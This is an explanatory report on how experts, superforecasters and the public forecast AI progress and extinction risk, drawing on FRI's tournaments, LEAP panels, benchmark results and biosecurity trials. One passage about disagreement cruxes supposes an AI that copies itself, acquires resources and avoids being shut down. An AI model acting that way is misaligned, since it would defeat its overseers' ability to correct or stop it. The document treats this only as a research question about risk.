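FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate was 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, close to the experts' answers. FRI then showed the same people the true probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, and the median for all causes fell to 1 in 15 million.

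The second set of answers is not a reliable measure of the public's true opinion. When FRI removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. The new format also used odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, which may itself have affected the answers.

FRI had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters when Karger gave his interview. An FRI employee, commenting on FRI's announcement, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already formed their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But a smaller effect could still be enormous. If both groups overstate small probabilities by the same large factor, the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both far too high, even though the experts would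 still see about eight times as much risk from AI. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups.

#### Lack of engagement

Some participants complained that others had made little effort. In the comments on FRI's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a forecast and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. Others doubted that written comments on a website were a good way to discuss such complicated subjects. With 59 questions to cover, teams also had little time for the few that mattered most.

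The writer Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never met the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that they had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. He added that even some of the "AI experts" might have worked on something like robot arms. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, agrees that they ranged from excellent to childish. But he replies that critics can always say participants should have spent more time, and that participants in this study put in more effort than those in earlier ones. FRI then ran a second project that tested the objection directly.

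### Sceptics and worried experts try again

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had eleven domain experts, whom FRI found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Because FRI chose these eleven for their concern about AI, their forecasts do not represent those of AI experts in general.

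The project lasted eight weeks and covered only AI. Participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. FRI asked them for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years.

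The concerned group's median went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the greater attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release, not to anything the sceptics had said. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This is moderate evidence that misunderstanding and lack of effort do not explain the disagreement, though it comes from a few people selected for their opposing views.

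#### The search for a crux

The participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would bring the two sides closer together. The best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

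The reduction is so small partly because the sceptics gave a "yes" a probability of only about 1%. A "yes" would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but a 1% chance of that rise adds only about a hundredth of a percentage point in expectation. The concerned group would become less worried if years of progress passed without such abilities appearing.

Many popular topics, including AI's near-term effects on the economy, were poor cruxes. One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect their peers to change their minds only in response to important new evidence, but it could also reflect social pressure.

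#### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population because of AI, and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Because FRI made both changes at once, the figures do not show how much each one narrowed the gap.

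Other answers suggest that disagreement about timing was important. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that many tasks would still need people.

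These dates reflected different assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics expected change to be slow, as it usually has been, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. They wanted to see AI systems do dangerous things before becoming more concerned. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theory and thought humanity's prospects would be poor once AI became much more capable than people. Many sceptics nonetheless considered their own forecasts alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

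McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better cruxes in *Conditional Trees* by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much each would affect their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. The questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harms, while experts also valued questions about whether researchers had succeeded in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But all the experts were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so it is unclear whether these preferences came from their professions or from their existing views on the risk.

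## How forecasts of AI progress turned out

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for 38 of the XPT's shorter-run questions whose answers were by then known, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

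However, individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Extrapolation had also beaten the average expert in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. Both rules were hard to beat in the XPT because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Sensible forecasters in either group would give similar answers to such questions, so the tie between the groups is only modest evidence that they are equally skilled.

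FRI found no link between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, so the most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. This removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, but it doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for such questions. With only 38 questions, luck in the scores could hide a real link. The scores also combine very different subjects, and someone who is good at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have no special insight into AI.

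### The AI questions

On AI alone, the experts did better than the superforecasters. Three questions were about language models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

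| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Neither group forecast these results well, but the experts were less surprised every time. If the four questions were independent, one could multiply the ratios to measure the total evidence in the experts' favour:

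2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65.

Someone who began undecided about whose probabilities to trust on AI would then be more than 98% sure (65/66) that the experts' were better than the superforecasters'.

But the questions are not independent, because all four results reflect AI improving faster than most people expected. In the extreme case, fast progress guarantees all four results and slow progress rules them all out. If the experts gave fast progress a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters gave it 9.7%, their respective averages across the four questions, then all four results together would favour the experts by only 24.6/9.7, or about 2.5 to 1, and the person who began undecided would be about 72% sure. The right figure is between 2.5 and 65, and probably much closer to 2.5, since three of the four questions were about the same kind of AI system over the same few years.

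Experts have also been badly wrong about AI benchmarks. In an earlier exercise by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark between 2021 and 2023, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

### Do experts simply expect more change?

The experts forecast green technology less accurately than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000.

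In all six cases, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did. They were more accurate than the superforecasters when change came quickly and less accurate when it came slowly. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to be optimistic about its progress, in which case the AI experts may have done better mainly because AI happened to advance quickly. Six results are too few to establish this, especially since FRI chose them for its summary and the AI and climate experts are different people.

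A trial in which AI helped less than expected offers another test. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It assigned them at random to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from mid-2025. Before the results came in, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these results:

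| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The samples were small, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The virologists seem to have been more wrong about novices than about AI. They thought nearly a third of novices could do the work without AI, perhaps because the work seems easier to people who do it for a living. Judging by the medians, they expected language models to add about ten percentage points, not much more than the superforecasters' eight. These results are good evidence that knowing a subject can mislead a forecaster, but weaker evidence that experts exaggerate technological change.

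In an earlier biology study, both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Participants forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

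The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The generalists gave similar answers. Both groups therefore expected the risk to rise roughly fivefold after an event that they wrongly thought was years away. The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

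The Active Site trial suggests that a high score on such a test doesn't translate directly into help for beginners in a laboratory. When the forecasters in that study learned the trial's results, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Those who had predicted the results best had initially put the risk at 0.18%, close to everyone else's estimate. Here too, accuracy on a short-run question was only weakly related to views about risk.

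### LEAP's forecasts from 2025

LEAP allows a more direct comparison, because its experts and superforecasters answer the same questions about AI, some of which FRI repeats. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, along with 60 superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The superforecasters wrote more than 100 words in 47% of their explanations, compared with 25% for the experts. The two groups mostly agreed in the first three surveys, but where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress.

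AI soon overtook many of these forecasts. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 75% by 2030, and 23% of experts predicted at least 90%. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

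The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, went out of date even faster. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% almost immediately, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. But a reader of FRI's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five problems. The four leading models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

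Neither group had an advantage in forecasting AI progress on the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Reynolds reports that the median probability of AI solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that summer of this happening during the year.

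FRI's question follows the prize rules, including the two-year wait that Dan Mayland noticed, so it may resolve as "no" even if the solution is correct. The wait was seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier. Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 will therefore probably score very well, although it was not a forecast of what AI could do.

The first version of LEAP's report misworded one of its most quoted results, giving the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. FRI had asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario best matched reality. An expert could answer 23% either because they were certain of that share or because it was their best guess despite great uncertainty, so the answers are not probabilities. FRI corrected the wording after criticism from the pseudonymous blogger titotal and another reader. The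 mistake did not affect the benchmark forecasts, for which FRI asked directly about scores.

### How the superforecasters changed their minds

In April and May 2026, FRI repeated a question from LEAP's first survey, which asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Panelists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved almost twice as far, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

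On some questions the superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians:

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
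| Year of artificial general intelligence, if it arrives by 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

Task length here means the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. The best result was 1.5 hours when FRI opened its survey. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, so both groups' forecasts for the end of the year were already almost out of date.

The superforecasters also expected AI to beat their score on ForecastBench by 2028, while the experts said 2030. The superforecasters' earlier date looks like the better forecast, although Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling them "bullish" because many thought the benchmark's design favoured AI.

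These changes count against the idea that superforecasters have a fixed bias towards slow progress. They started lower than the experts and moved further in response to the same evidence, as good forecasters should. But because they started lower, they were further behind in 2025, the year for which outcomes are now available. A policymaker who relied on them in 2022 would have had to wait about four years for them to catch up.

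Superforecasters now give a higher probability than experts to at least one kind of harm from AI. In the next LEAP survey, their median probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 was 70%, compared with the experts' 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. For much larger disasters, the probability experts give depends heavily on how fast they expect AI to progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

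### Who came closest?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. His comparison is useful but not neutral, because he is a LEAP panelist whose own forecasts are included in it, and he chose the questions after seeing many of the results. Several of the questions also measure closely related abilities, a weakness they share with the four XPT questions.

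Some of the errors were still large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Cautious forecasts were more accurate for the wider economy, where most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on output or employment by now.

Todd's explanation for his own mistakes may also apply to other people's. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to expect that if a benchmark score had risen from 2% to 4%, a similar amount of progress would later raise it from 10% to 12%. In the early stages, it is more likely to double again, from 10% to 20%. Extrapolation works well only when the forecaster picks the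 right trend and the right scale.

Being an AI researcher does little to prevent these errors. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. If the September 2026 solution holds up, that estimate was about 28 years too late. LEAP's experts had been much less sceptical, giving a 60% chance by 2040. The two surveys used different questions, but the contrast suggests that experts' accuracy depends on which experts are surveyed.

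A group that paid unusually close attention to AI did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited them, mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's LEAP forecast for the end of 2026 had been only 32%, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel.

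The AI Digest group were also close on two other benchmarks, but they overestimated the score on a software-fixing test (forecast 88%, actual 80.9%) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, actual 82%). They did worse outside benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

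These respondents were not a random sample of AI professionals, and the survey had no separate group of superforecasters. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the group's success doesn't show that people who expect AI to transform the world soon are better forecasters. As in the XPT, short-run accuracy did little to settle a disagreement about the longer run.

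### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may soon replace both groups on short-run questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated them. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Metaculus keeps its comparison current by running regular contests between people and AI. In summer 2026 its ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, as Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap had been about 20 points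 in the second quarter of 2025. None of these contests can test forecasts about risks decades away. Alexander also notes that AI forecasters, like the best human ones, have kept underestimating AI progress.
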